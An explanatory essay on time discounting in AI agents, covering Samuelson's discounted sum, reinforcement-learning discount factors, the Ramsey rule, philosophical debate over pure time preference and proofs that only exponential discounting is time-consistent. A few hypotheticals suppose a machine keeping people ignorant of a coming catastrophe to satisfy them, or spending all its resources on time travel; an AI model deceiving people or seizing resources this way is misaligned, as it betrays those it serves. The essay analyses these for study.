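# Time discounting of future utility by AI agents, and whether it is justified

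## What does it mean for an agent to discount the future?

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. A person who would rather have £100 today than £105 next year discounts the later sum, and so does a government that accepts a larger loss in 2100 to avoid a smaller one now. Economists have studied such choices since the nineteenth century, often to work out how much a nation should save, or how much it should spend today to limit climate change. Computer scientists later applied the same mathematics to artificial agents. An agent, in their sense, is anything that picks actions to bring about some results rather than others. A program that plays chess or runs a warehouse needs some way to compare a gain on the next move with a gain a thousand moves later, and discounting is the usual way.

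"Benefit" can mean utility, resources or reward, and much of the confusion about discounting comes from not saying which. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Resources are whatever the agent can use to get utility, such as money, energy or computing time. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, reward is the score the program receives at each step. Designers usually treat reward as the agent's utility for that step, but they can also reward a program for accumulating resources, in which case a discount on reward is a discount on resources.

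### Samuelson's sum

The standard formula comes from a five-page article that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937, and the article was mainly about something else. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs it, Samuelson wanted a way to measure utility from observed behaviour. Give a person a sum of money at the start of a period, let whatever stays unspent earn interest, and watch how the person spreads the spending over time. If the person is maximising a total of known form, the pattern of spending reveals the shape of the utility function. To write down that total Samuelson needed a rule for adding up utility at different dates, and picked a simple one. In the notation of Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, slightly simplified, it reads:

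U = D(0)u(c₀) + D(1)u(c₁) + D(2)u(c₂) + …, where D(t) = (1/(1 + ρ))ᵗ

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are consumption, the resources the agent uses up in each period, and u(c) is the utility it gets from them in that period. The discount function D(t) is the weight the agent currently gives to a benefit that arrives after a delay t. The present has full weight, so D(0) = 1, and ρ is a constant discount rate.

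It is often easier to write 1/(1 + ρ) as a single number γ, the discount factor, so that D(t) = γᵗ. Each step of delay multiplies the weight by γ. With a factor of 0.95 per year, a benefit next year has 95% of the weight of the same benefit now, and a benefit the year after has about 90%. The discount rate is the proportional fall in weight per unit of time, here 5% a year. Samuelson's ρ would be 5.26%, because 1/1.0526 is 0.95, and the continuous-time rate would be 5.13%, but the difference rarely matters at low rates. A high rate and a low factor both mean steep discounting. The technical literature sometimes uses these terms differently. In lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, γ itself is called the "discount rate".

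Discounting at a constant rate is called exponential, or geometric. In hyperbolic discounting, the rate falls as the delay grows, and a benefit t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, a hyperbolic agent starts out discounting at about 5% a year, much like an exponential agent with a factor of 0.95. But the hyperbolic agent gives a benefit a century away a sixth of its full weight, while the exponential agent gives it about a 170th.

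Samuelson's sum also makes assumptions unrelated to delay. It adds up the utility of each period separately, so an agent that follows it cannot prefer a steady life to one with large ups and downs if the two have the same discounted total. What the agent consumed yesterday also cannot affect what it wants today. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, the model implies that a person's choice between Italian and Thai food tonight should not depend on having eaten Italian last night. Samuelson knew about these limits. He called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum and denied that it was a standard of welfare, but later economists came to treat it as a norm of rationality.

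### The same sum inside a learning machine

Reinforcement learning took the formula over almost unchanged. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe the set-up in general terms. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns a reward and an observation. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history the agent might have behind it, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

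R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the present step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. With γ = 0 the agent cares about nothing beyond the immediate reward. As γ approaches 1 it becomes more and more farsighted.

This choice was made mostly for convenience. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to practical motives, including the wish to make precise theoretical statements. A discounted sum of bounded rewards stays finite even if the agent runs forever. For example, with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at every step, the sum is exactly 20.

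In economics, Samuelson discounted the utility of consumption. A reinforcement learner discounts reward, and the formula doesn't specify whether that reward stands for something good in itself or for a means to it. In a program that trades shares, with profit as its reward, γ discounts money, while in a program whose reward tracks the comfort of patients, the same γ discounts something much closer to utility. Two programs with identical settings can therefore raise quite different questions about whether the discount makes sense.

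### What a rate amounts to in numbers

Exponential weights shrink faster than most people expect. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the weight on a benefit a century away is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0059, so one unit of benefit now counts as much as about 169 units in a hundred years.

A discount factor also determines how far ahead an agent effectively looks. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the delay beyond which no more than half of the total weight remains. For exponential discounting, this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or 13.5 steps when γ = 0.95. If each step is a year, half of the total weight falls within about 14 years. Some researchers prefer the simpler measure 1/(1 − γ), which gives 20 steps for the same factor; the first 20 steps hold about 64% of the weight. The table uses Hutter's definition, rounded up to whole steps.

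| Discount factor per step | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 100 steps | Units after 100 steps that equal one unit now | Effective horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 1.1 | 693 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 2.7 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.0059 | 169 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.00003 | about 37,600 | 7 |

How heavily an agent discounts the future depends on both its discount factor and how long each step lasts. With a factor of 0.99 per step, about half the total weight falls on the next 69 steps. That is about seven seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and 69 years for a program that makes one decision a year.

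An agent still gives some weight to rewards beyond its effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, it will give up one unit today for 200 units in a century if it believes it can get them. Steep discounting makes an agent indifferent to the far future only to the extent that the far future offers no very large rewards.

Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over long periods. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves compares the economists Nicholas Stern, whose 2007 review for the UK government used a rate of 1.4% a year, and William Nordhaus, who used 5%. Preventing £1 million of climate damage in a hundred years is worth up to about £247,000 today at Stern's rate, but only about £6,700 at Nordhaus's. According to Greaves, this difference in rates explains nearly all of their disagreement over how much action on climate change pays for itself.

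### Utility and resources

Both of those rates apply to resources, and discounting resources is different from discounting utility. Frank Ramsey drew this distinction in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), nine years before Samuelson's article. Ramsey supposed that a person can borrow or lend freely at a given interest rate, say 5%. £1 now and £1.05 next year must then be equally welcome, however patient the person is, because the person can always exchange one for the other. People therefore discount money at the market rate, which doesn't show how much they care about next year's enjoyment compared with this year's.

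The same holds for machines. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) repeat the borrowing argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. They write its objective as a sum of terms D(t) × U(resources consumed at t), where the discount function D applies to utility. How the system values resources at different dates depends on D, the shape of U, and what the system can do with resources in the meantime.

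Pure time preference means caring less about later utility only because it is later. Derived discounting means preferring earlier resources or rewards for some further reason. Frederick and colleagues draw much the same distinction with the terms "time preference" and "time discounting", and criticize Samuelson for reducing a century of thought about separate motives to a single parameter in his model. For instance, the Scottish economist John Rae had argued in 1834 that sailors and soldiers spend freely because they may not live to enjoy their savings. Such spending is a response to risk, and doesn't show how much they would value the later enjoyment if they got it.

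An agent with no pure time preference is temporally neutral, but it can still care a good deal about dates. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* uses an example from the economist Robert Strotz, in which someone who orders champagne for a birthday wants it on the birthday and values it far less a week late. The person wants the champagne for the party, so if the party moved, the preferred date would move too.

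For an agent that weighs utility at all times equally, two reasons to want resources early stand out even in a world without risk.

The more obvious reason an agent might want resources sooner is that it can invest them. Suppose a program aims only to prove as many theorems as possible over the next thirty years, and values a theorem in year thirty as much as one today. It can rent out computers and buy more with the proceeds, so its stock grows by 5% a year. A hundred computers now will become about 116 in three years, so the program will choose a hundred today over 110 in three years. It has no pure time preference, and wants computers early because it cares about the theorems it will prove later, though an observer who saw only that choice might think it was impatient.

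The other reason is that the more resources someone has, the less good an extra unit usually does them. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. A hundred pounds matters more to a poor student than to the prosperous surgeon the student will become. An agent that expects to be richer later therefore has reason to prefer an extra unit now, even if it counts present and future happiness equally.

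### The Ramsey rule

Economists combine pure time preference and growing wealth in one short formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate on resources. An investment must earn more than this to be worth the consumption the agent gives up for it.
- δ (delta) is the discount rate on utility, that is, the rate of pure time preference.
- η (eta) measures how quickly marginal utility diminishes. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra unit falls by about η%.
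- g is the growth rate of consumption.

The rule can be derived by considering an agent that gives up one unit of consumption now, invests it for a short time dt at a return r, and gets back 1 + r·dt units. Meanwhile, its consumption grows by the proportion g·dt, which lowers the utility of an extra unit by the proportion ηg·dt. If the agent has pure time preference, the weight it puts on that utility also falls, by the proportion δ·dt. The trade breaks even when the return equals the sum of these two losses: r·dt = δ·dt + ηg·dt. Dividing by dt gives the rule, r = δ + ηg. Ramsey wrote the equation with the terms in a different order, so that marginal utility along the best plan falls at a rate equal to the interest rate minus the discount rate on utility.

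If δ = 0, η = 1 and g = 2% a year, the rule gives a discount rate on consumption of r = 0 + 1 × 2% = 2%. Setting η to 1 means that utility is the logarithm of consumption, so an agent with twice as much gets half as much utility from an extra unit. After 35 years the agent is twice as rich, and an extra unit adds half as much utility as it would today. After a century it is about 7.4 times as rich, so one unit now is worth about 7.4 units then. Because δ = 0, the agent does not discount utility itself, and it gives happiness in a hundred years the same weight as equal happiness today.

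The total discount rate is a poor guide to patience. According to official figures that Greaves collects, a 2005 French government report set δ at zero but still arrived at 4% a year, because it set η at 2 and g at 2%. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance included 1.5% for pure time preference but arrived at a lower total of 3.5%. Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed only partly about how much to care about later generations. Stern's 1.4% consisted of 0.1% for δ and 1.3% for growth, while Nordhaus's 5% consisted of 1% for δ and 4% for growth. Three quarters of the gap therefore came from their views on future wealth and on how much less an extra pound is worth to the rich.

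The growth term also depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. If an agent expects to grow poorer by 1% a year, then with δ = 0 and η = 1 the rule gives a rate of minus 1%, and the agent should value later resources above earlier ones. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, concludes that over the long and uncertain spans of climate policy a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the considerations it is supposed to capture. Many specialists seem to share some of this unease. In *The Future, Now*, Groom, Drupp and colleagues (2022) report a survey in which experts gave their preferred values for δ, η and g, and separately the long-term rate they would recommend. The rule gave an average of 3.48% when applied to the experts' own inputs, but the rates they recommended averaged 2.27%. Among other things, the simple rule leaves out uncertainty about growth,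 which tends to lower the rate.

Adding the return on investment to the formula as a further term would count it twice. Suppose an agent with δ = 0 and η = 1 can earn 5% while its consumption grows at only 2%. The Ramsey rule requires a return of only 2%, so the agent is consuming too much and should save more. Saving more lowers consumption now and raises it later, which makes consumption grow faster, and the agent should keep adjusting until growth reaches 5%. The market return equals the Ramsey rate when an agent follows its best plan. When it does not, as Greaves explains, the Ramsey rate is the test of whether a project is better than consuming the resources now, and the market return is the test of whether some other investment would be better still.

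The rule also suggests a way to measure pure time preference, because r equals δ when g is zero. The American economist Irving Fisher had defined pure time preference in much this way in 1930, as the trade-off a person makes between two years in which consumption is the same. Samuelson had the same idea for his experiment, which was to vary the interest rate until the person spends at a constant pace. The rate at that point is the person's discount rate on utility. This is hard to arrange for a person and often harder for an AI agent, because it may be unclear what the agent consumes, or whether it consumes anything.

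Some disputes about discounting in AI agents concern δ, the rate at which an agent discounts later utility as such. These include whether an agent may have a positive δ at all and whether an endless future forces one on it. A designer who deliberately builds a short-sighted agent for safety is also choosing a δ. Other disputes concern uncertainty, poor foresight and rivals, each of which can make even an agent with δ = 0 want its resources or rewards early. How strongly they do so is largely a matter of fact and calculation. Some questions involve both δ and these other factors. Requiring an agent to stick to its own plans restricts the shape of its discount function, whatever its reasons for discounting. An agent that acts for several people has to deal with principals (the people it serves) who differ both in patience and in how rich they expect to become. An experimenter who offers one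 of today's language models a choice between $100 now and $110 next month observes only the combined effect of δ and the other factors, and needs further evidence to tell how much of it, if any, is due to δ.

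## Is it defensible to care less about later utility as such?

Pure time preference, the δ of the Ramsey rule, means giving less weight to a headache next year than to an equally bad headache today when only the date differs. Most philosophers who have written about it think the two headaches matter equally. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that they broadly agree δ should be zero, but suspects they have neglected one kind of reason. *Government discounting controversies*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, concludes that the arguments for a rate at or near zero are weak when examined closely.

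### The case for equal weight

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published 1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked how far people should consider posterity when its interests conflict with their own. He answered that, from a universal point of view, the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of that person's happiness. His one qualification was that our effects on later people, and even on whether they exist, are less certain. That is a reason to discount for uncertainty, and it leaves δ at zero. Ramsey more bluntly called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination.

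In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen added an argument from the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose a woman could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly happier in the next, and everyone else would be equally happy either way, so the later life is better by the Pareto principle. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a life a hundred years later gets only 37% of the weight, so it would have to contain 2.7 times as much happiness to count equally. Someone who discounts later utility can reject the Pareto principle in such cases, but then has to explain for whom the earlier life is better, since it is worse for the woman and makes no difference to anyone else.

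Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on an academic blog, argues that because generations overlap, a planner who discounts utility favours older people over younger ones who are already alive, and not only the living over the unborn, as people often picture it. At 3% a year, a good year at the age of forty counts for less than half as much if the person was born 25 years later, so a parent's could count for about twice as much as their child's.

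### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2008 blog post, *Against Discount Rates*, that later utility should not count for less merely because it is later. He rejected the idea that it is literally 5% more important for a poor family to have clean water in 2008 than for a similar family to have it in 2009, and compared such discounting to racial discrimination. He accepted discounting for inflation, for the return on other investments, and for catastrophes that might destroy resources or the people who would use them.

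The comparison with race is not exact, because a person's race stays the same, whereas every year is the present at some point. One might think this makes it fair for each generation to favour itself, but people in 2008 can harm those of 2100, who can do nothing to them in return.

Yudkowsky also calculated that, at a 5% rate, saving one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later, or of a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) after 4,490 years. A lower rate only postpones the problem. At 0.1% a year, one person today counts as much as 1.1 people in a century, which many would accept, but the ratio still reaches a googol after about 230,000 years. A defender of a small δ could answer that nobody now alive can do much for people that far away. That is true of most decisions, but not of those that affect whether humanity survives, which Yudkowsky had in mind.

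Yudkowsky met would-be designers of artificial general intelligence who could not make their mathematics work for an infinite future, so they proposed that the machine plan only a thousand years ahead. This cut-off is a crude discount function, with D(t) = 1 for the first thousand years and zero after that. He objected that the machine would accept an action that blew up the galaxy, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later.

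One of his readers replied that the outcome depends on what the machine's utility measures. If its aim is to satisfy people, and people in the thousandth year do not want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, then the machine has a reason within its horizon to prevent the explosion. This works only if those people know the explosion is coming, and the machine might find it easier to keep them ignorant.

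### Why an agent might discount utility anyway

The simplest defence of pure time preference comes from David Hume, who held that people can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but not what to want. He thought that preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good is no more contrary to reason than any other preference. On this view, an agent with a δ of 5% makes no mistake as long as it has its facts right and acts coherently. Yudkowsky's arithmetic describes what such an agent would choose. Finding those choices appalling is a good reason not to build the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent has made a mistake.

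Hume's defence protects every preference equally, even ones that seem irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday, and he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. If he was right, there are some rational limits on what an agent may care about, and a defender of δ has to explain why being later is a better reason for indifference than being on a Tuesday.

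Parfit's own work suggests an explanation. Memories, intentions and character traits link a person today to the same person in forty years, and these links weaken with time. If people care about their own future because of such links, their concern may reasonably fade as the links do. One of Yudkowsky's readers estimated that, of a dollar that arrives in a year, 99 cents go to the present "me" and one cent goes to somebody different. If the drift continued at that rate, the discount factor would be 0.99 per year.

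But people do not change at a steady pace. Most change more between fifteen and twenty-five than between forty-five and fifty-five, so a discount based on personal change would be steep in some decades and shallow in others. A program whose goals and memories stayed fixed would have no reason of this kind to discount, while one that its developer retrained every month might have a strong one. This is derived discounting applied to utility, since the agent cares less because of the change, not the date. It also covers only the agent's own future. My weaker ties to my later self give me no reason to care less about a stranger's pain in 2100. Parfit thought the argument could also count against imprudence, because if my older self is partly like another person, leaving burdens to that self begins to look like leaving them to someone else.

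### Would a discounting machine try to reach the past?

Yudkowsky wrote his post after Carl Shulman gave him an argument he thought was new. Shulman argued that an AI with a discount rate of 5% a year would have a nearly infinite incentive to spend all its resources on attempting time travel, perhaps by searching for wormholes into the past.

The argument applies the weight 0.95ᵗ to the past by using negative values of t. A benefit a century ago then has 169 times the weight of one today. Seen from 2008, a benefit in 1600 has about 1.2 billion times the weight. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who would not burn 1.2 billion people alive today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 does not really have a pure time preference of 5%.

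Such a machine would have reason to search for a way to reach the past even if success were very unlikely. If it sees one chance in a trillion of reaching the past, a benefit 540 years ago is worth more to it, in expectation, than a certain benefit of the same size today, and each further year back adds about 5% to that expected value. The machine would lose its reason to search only if the chance of reaching a given year fell by more than 5% for every year further back.

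The weak step is applying the discount function to negative t. A discount function assigns weights to delays, and Samuelson's sum starts at the present. An agent can discount the future at 5% a year and give the past full weight or no weight. Its ordinary choices would never reveal which, because they cannot change the past. The difference would matter only if there were a working time machine, and a designer who worried about that could set D(t) to zero for every t below zero.

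Shulman's argument works against an agent that ties its discount weights to calendar dates, but a reinforcement learner usually counts its own steps. If it travelled back to 1600, its next reward would still have weight γ, so it would gain nothing from the trip.

Another reader asked whether an AI with δ = 0 would spend everything on trying to escape the universe before it runs down. This problem is only partly about discounting, because any agent that multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can develop such an obsession.

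Still, an agent that discounts only future utility can come to regret its choices, because its values depend on where it stands in time. Suppose it multiplies utility by 0.4 for each day of delay, which is a very steep discount. On Monday it can choose one unit of utility on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. To the agent, the two units are worth as much as 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 units on Tuesday, so it chooses the one. On Wednesday, if it gives past and present equal weight, it judges that it gave up two units for one. It has learned nothing new since Monday, when it could have predicted this regret.

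This regret is milder than a preference reversal, in which an agent tries to undo its own plan before completing it. An agent that treats discounting as only a preference may be able to live with some regret. The regret is a bigger problem for someone who defends discounting as a view about which outcome is better, since that view should not change just because time has passed.

### Hanson's defence of market rates

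The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in 2008 with *For Discount Rates*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He began with an example about space instead of time. A billionaire wants to benefit mankind by building a device to deflect asteroids, and must decide how much protection to give each part of the globe. It seems biased to prefer some places to others, so the billionaire protects every place equally. The billionaire also publishes a list of what it would cost to raise or lower protection in each place.

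Rich, crowded cities towards the poles then offer more than the listed cost for extra protection. The billionaire accepts, since the cities gain and there is more money to help everybody. Poor and thinly populated places near the equator ask for less protection and a share of the savings in cash. The billionaire agrees, since that helps them too. Although the only aim was to help people, protection ends up very unequal because people differ in wealth and in what they want.

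Hanson then changed the example from places to times. The billionaire now builds a device that protects future years from disasters, and again starts by protecting them all equally. People in the future cannot make offers, but the billionaire can guess what they would offer and can use financial markets to pass money forward to them. If people in some later year would rather have money than protection, the billionaire should protect them less and invest the savings for them. After all these trades, the balance of protection between years matches the market rate of return.

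Someone who doesn't discount future happiness (δ = 0) can still discount future money at the market rate. Suppose that investments earn 2% a year after inflation and that a flood in a hundred years will do £1 million of damage. A flood wall would cost £200,000 today. The same £200,000, invested, would grow to about £1.45 million, enough to compensate the victims in full with £450,000 left over. A benefactor who cares about the victims exactly as much as about people today should therefore invest the money instead of building the wall, provided that the money will reach them and can make up for their loss.

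Hanson's main argument defends discounting resources at a market rate and deferring to what future people would choose for themselves. Yudkowsky had exempted that kind of discounting at the start of his post, so the argument only partly answers him. The deference counts against a positive δ, because it accepts future people's own valuation of their lives. The argument also depends on there being someone to compensate, and a disaster that kills everyone leaves no one for an investment fund to pay.

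Hanson's further argument bears more directly on δ. At 2% a year, an investment grows by a factor of about 10¹⁰³ in 12,000 years. Even with one chance in a thousand that anyone will be there to receive it, the expected return is about 10¹⁰⁰ to one. He asked how anyone can claim to care about the far future at all if helping it is so easy and hardly anybody does it. People who cared would have bid up the price of future resources long ago. He suspected that those who worry about distant generations mostly want to control them.

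The sum itself is unrealistic, because the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms and no economy within it could pay a return of a googol to one. The argument still has some force with a smaller sum, but people may also invest little because they doubt that any fund would last. Hanson himself mentioned that many terms in wills are legally unenforceable and that charities must spend part of their capital each year, though he took the survival of these barriers as more evidence that people do not care about the far future. Even if they do not, that does not answer Yudkowsky's question, which was whether they are right not to care.

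### Is all discounting in a machine instrumental?

In 2010 and 2011 two online commenters, writing as Perplexed and Tim Tyler, argued about whether a machine needs any discount rate of its own. Tyler thought that nearly all discounting is instrumental, meaning that it derives from other concerns. Agents may die before a reward arrives, can do less with it as they age, and find the distant future hard to predict and influence. A capable machine can work out how much these things matter. If its designers write a fixed rate into its goals instead, the machine will keep that rate even after it has learned to predict further ahead or has made itself safer. Tyler advised telling the machine what state of the world you want and letting it decide what to do early.

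Perplexed accepted that such reasons exist and did not want to build them into anyone's utility function. The disagreement was about whether discounting later utility can still be justified once those reasons are accounted for. Perplexed thought that an extra 10 units of utility now may well be worth more than an extra 11 in twenty years, and that a rational and moral agent could have this preference without any further reason.

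Perplexed also questioned an argument for δ = 0 that appeals to the idea that moral value does not change with time. Write V(t, s) for the value that someone at time t gives to a life saved at time s, in years. There are two ways to state the idea:

- V(0, 1) = V(0, 101): a life next year and a life in 101 years have the same value today.
- V(0, 1) = V(100, 101): someone a century from now should care about the following year as much as we care about next year.

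Perplexed accepted only the equation with V(100, 101). That equation requires people at different dates to have the same attitude to delay, and any fixed discount function satisfies it. The equation with V(0, 101) rules out discounting, so anyone who uses it as a premise assumes the conclusion. I think this is a fair criticism of appealing to timelessness alone, but it does not apply to the Pareto argument or the problem of the past.

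Perplexed's positive case was thinner.

One suggestion was that a decision-maker in 2007 should care more about a family that needs water in 2008 than one that needs it in 2009, because there will be another year to help the 2009 family. Tyler classed this reason as instrumental, which seems right, because it would disappear if there were no later chance to help the 2009 family. Perplexed also made a separate argument, using an endless series of games of go, that an agent with an unlimited future needs to discount.

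Another commenter thought the question rested on a confusion about units. In Samuelson's sum, "utility" can mean either the utility of each period, u(c), or the total, U, which ranks entire histories of the world. If "a unit of utility" means a unit of U, then any preference about timing is already part of it. Nobody can receive such a unit in twenty years, because it measures how much better one whole history is than another. A history that is better by 11 units ranks above one that is better by 10, regardless of when the good things in it happen, so discounting those units again would count the delay twice.

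Perplexed called this a sensible convention but pointed out that it does not settle the dispute. One can still ask whether a family's clean water adds more to U in 2012 than it would in 2013, and whether it is a moral mistake to have a U of that kind. Perplexed thought the water does add more in 2012 and that having such a U is not a moral mistake. The convention is still useful to a designer because it shows that a pure time preference belongs only in the weights that turn the utility of each period into U.

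Tyler proposed detecting fundamental discounting from outside by watching whether an agent discounts less when its life becomes safer. A third commenter objected that this would show only whether the agent responds sensibly to risk. Suppose two agents both cut their yearly risk of death from 3% to 1%. One has no pure time preference, so its total discount rate falls from 3% to 1%. The other has a δ of 2%, so its total rate falls from about 5% to about 3%. The drop is the same for both, and only the extra 2% distinguishes them. Tyler then revised the test to predict how steeply an agent should discount given its risk of death, ageing and uncertainty, and to treat any departure from that prediction as a sign of fundamental discounting. The objector accepted this version.

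Perplexed and Tyler disagreed less than their tone suggested. Tyler held the Humean view that agents may have any utility function, with or without discounting, and need not justify it to anyone. Perplexed did not want to hard-wire a discount rate into a machine, and hoped that an AI would learn its values, including discounting, by studying people. Their main disagreement was about whether human impatience is worth copying. Tyler compared it to a hangover that people would pass on to their machines, while Perplexed saw it as part of what people value.

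### An agent's own ends and an altruist's

Ramsey accepted discounting in a talk in February 1925 but rejected it in a 1928 article. In the talk, he told a private discussion society in Cambridge that he pictured the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time, saying that the world will cool and everything will die, but that this is a long way off and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers whether Ramsey changed his mind before 1928 or merely wrote more respectably for a journal. He prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and the proper rate for public decisions in the article.

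On Akao's reading there is no contradiction. An agent that pursues its own ends can judge outcomes from its own point of view, and Hume's defence applies to it. It may regret some of its choices, and others may find its taste strange, but none of the arguments above shows that it has made a mistake everyone would have to recognise. An impartial altruist, however, sets out to count everyone's happiness equally, and fails to do that if it gives less weight to people who live later.

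An altruist might let each person discount their own later years while treating generations equally. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* that the rates within and between generations must match to avoid strongly counterintuitive results. Suppose a planner discounts each life at 3% a year from birth but does not discount between generations. Relief from the same pain, in the same year, would then count about five times as much for a one-year-old as for a 55-year-old. Cowen thinks both rates can plausibly be zero.

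Partiality lies between self-interest and full impartiality. Most people think it permissible to do more for their own children than for strangers, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow suggested that a generation may favour itself and its near descendants in the same way. Mogensen thinks philosophers have neglected this argument, and in a talk he quotes Nicholas Stern calling it the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction". Parfit had made two objections to it. The first is that partiality may excuse giving strangers a smaller benefit, but not doing them grave harm. The second is that the decline in our concern should level off, because people a thousand years from now are hardly more distant relations, in any sense that matters, than people nine hundred years from now, whereas an exponential discount keeps reducing people's weight by the same proportion with each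 additional year.

Arrow had another worry, that a zero rate demands too much of people now. He calculated that under plausible assumptions it would require them to save more than two thirds of their income. Ramsey had already found that a family with £500 a year should save about £300. A simple model shows where such numbers come from. Suppose all income is the return r on capital. The Ramsey rule makes consumption grow at g = (r − δ)/η along the best plan, and capital has to grow at the same rate, so the share of income saved is g/r, or

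(1 − δ/r)/η

With δ = 0, the share of income people should save is 1/η. If η is 1.5, they should save two thirds, close to Arrow's figure. With the same η, a δ of 2% and a return of 5% would lower the share to 40%. Keeping δ at 0 but raising η to 3 lowers it further, to a third, because a higher η gives less weight to extra consumption by people who will be richer anyway. For this reason, some economists who find the sacrifice excessive have revised η rather than δ.

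Cowen and Parfit's more basic reply was that valuing later happiness as much as present happiness does not commit anyone to maximising the total. People can believe they are entitled to keep much of what they earn, rather than give it to the poor today or to rich people in the future, without believing that anyone's happiness is worth less because of when it occurs.

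## Which ways of discounting let an agent keep to its own plans?

Hume's defence of pure time preference covers only agents that act coherently, and some ways of discounting make that difficult. They can lead an agent to make a plan and later abandon it, even though it has learned nothing new. A discount function is time-consistent if, without new information, the plan an agent judges best now is still best by its own standards later.

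Many people fail this test with small sums of money. Lattimore and Hutter recount that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they take $100 at once over $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same reversal. Suppose an agent treats dollars as reward and gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t). Today the $100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 the $100 has its full value, while the $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about 91.7. The agent's preference switches on day 25, when both sums are worth 50.

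An exponential agent never switches. It prefers the $110 if 110γ is greater than 100, where γ is its daily discount factor, so γ must be above about 0.909. Delaying both payments by another thirty days multiplies both values by γ³⁰, which cannot change which is larger.

### Strotz's result

Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that if discount weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. He imagined a person who draws up the best schedule for consuming a fixed stock of something and later reconsiders it.

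For example, suppose a person with logarithmic utility has 110 units to consume over three days, so the best plan divides the units in proportion to the weights on the days. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the person plans to consume 60 units today, 30 tomorrow and 20 on the last day. The next morning, 50 units remain. Weights are counted from the current day, so the two remaining days now have weights of 1 and 1/2, and the person consumes about 33 units and leaves about 17 for the last day. With exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the second day counts twice as much as the third on both mornings, so the person keeps to the plan.

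The proof generalises this comparison. A plan survives if the relative weight of any two dates does not change as those dates approach. Today, the weight of day n + 1 relative to day n is D(n + 1)/D(n). When day n arrives, the same two days have delays of 1 and 0, so the ratio is D(1)/D(0), which equals D(1) because D(0) = 1. The two ratios must be equal for every n, so each further day of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. Calling that number γ gives D(t) = γᵗ. An agent that does not discount also keeps to its plans, because its γ is 1.

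### Weights that depend on the date

Strotz's result assumes that the agent applies the same discount function afresh each day. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let the weights change as the agent ages. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent exactly when, for every time k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

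dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for all t from k onwards.

In other words, the agent's later weights must be a rescaling of its original ones.

In one direction, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same. For the other direction, suppose the agent must choose between a reward r₁ at time t₁ and a reward r₂ at a later time t₂, and the rewards are set so that the agent is indifferent at time 1. This requires r₁/r₂ = d₁(t₂)/d₁(t₁). If the agent were not also indifferent at time k, a small change to one of the rewards would make its preferences at the two times conflict. A consistent agent must therefore give the two dates the same relative weight at time k as at time 1. Since this holds for every pair of dates, the two sets of weights can differ only by a constant factor αₖ.

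If weights depend only on delay, then d₂(t + 1) = d₁(t). Consistency also requires d₂(t + 1) = α₂ × d₁(t + 1). Each original weight is therefore 1/α₂ times the one before it, so the discounting must be exponential, as Strotz showed.

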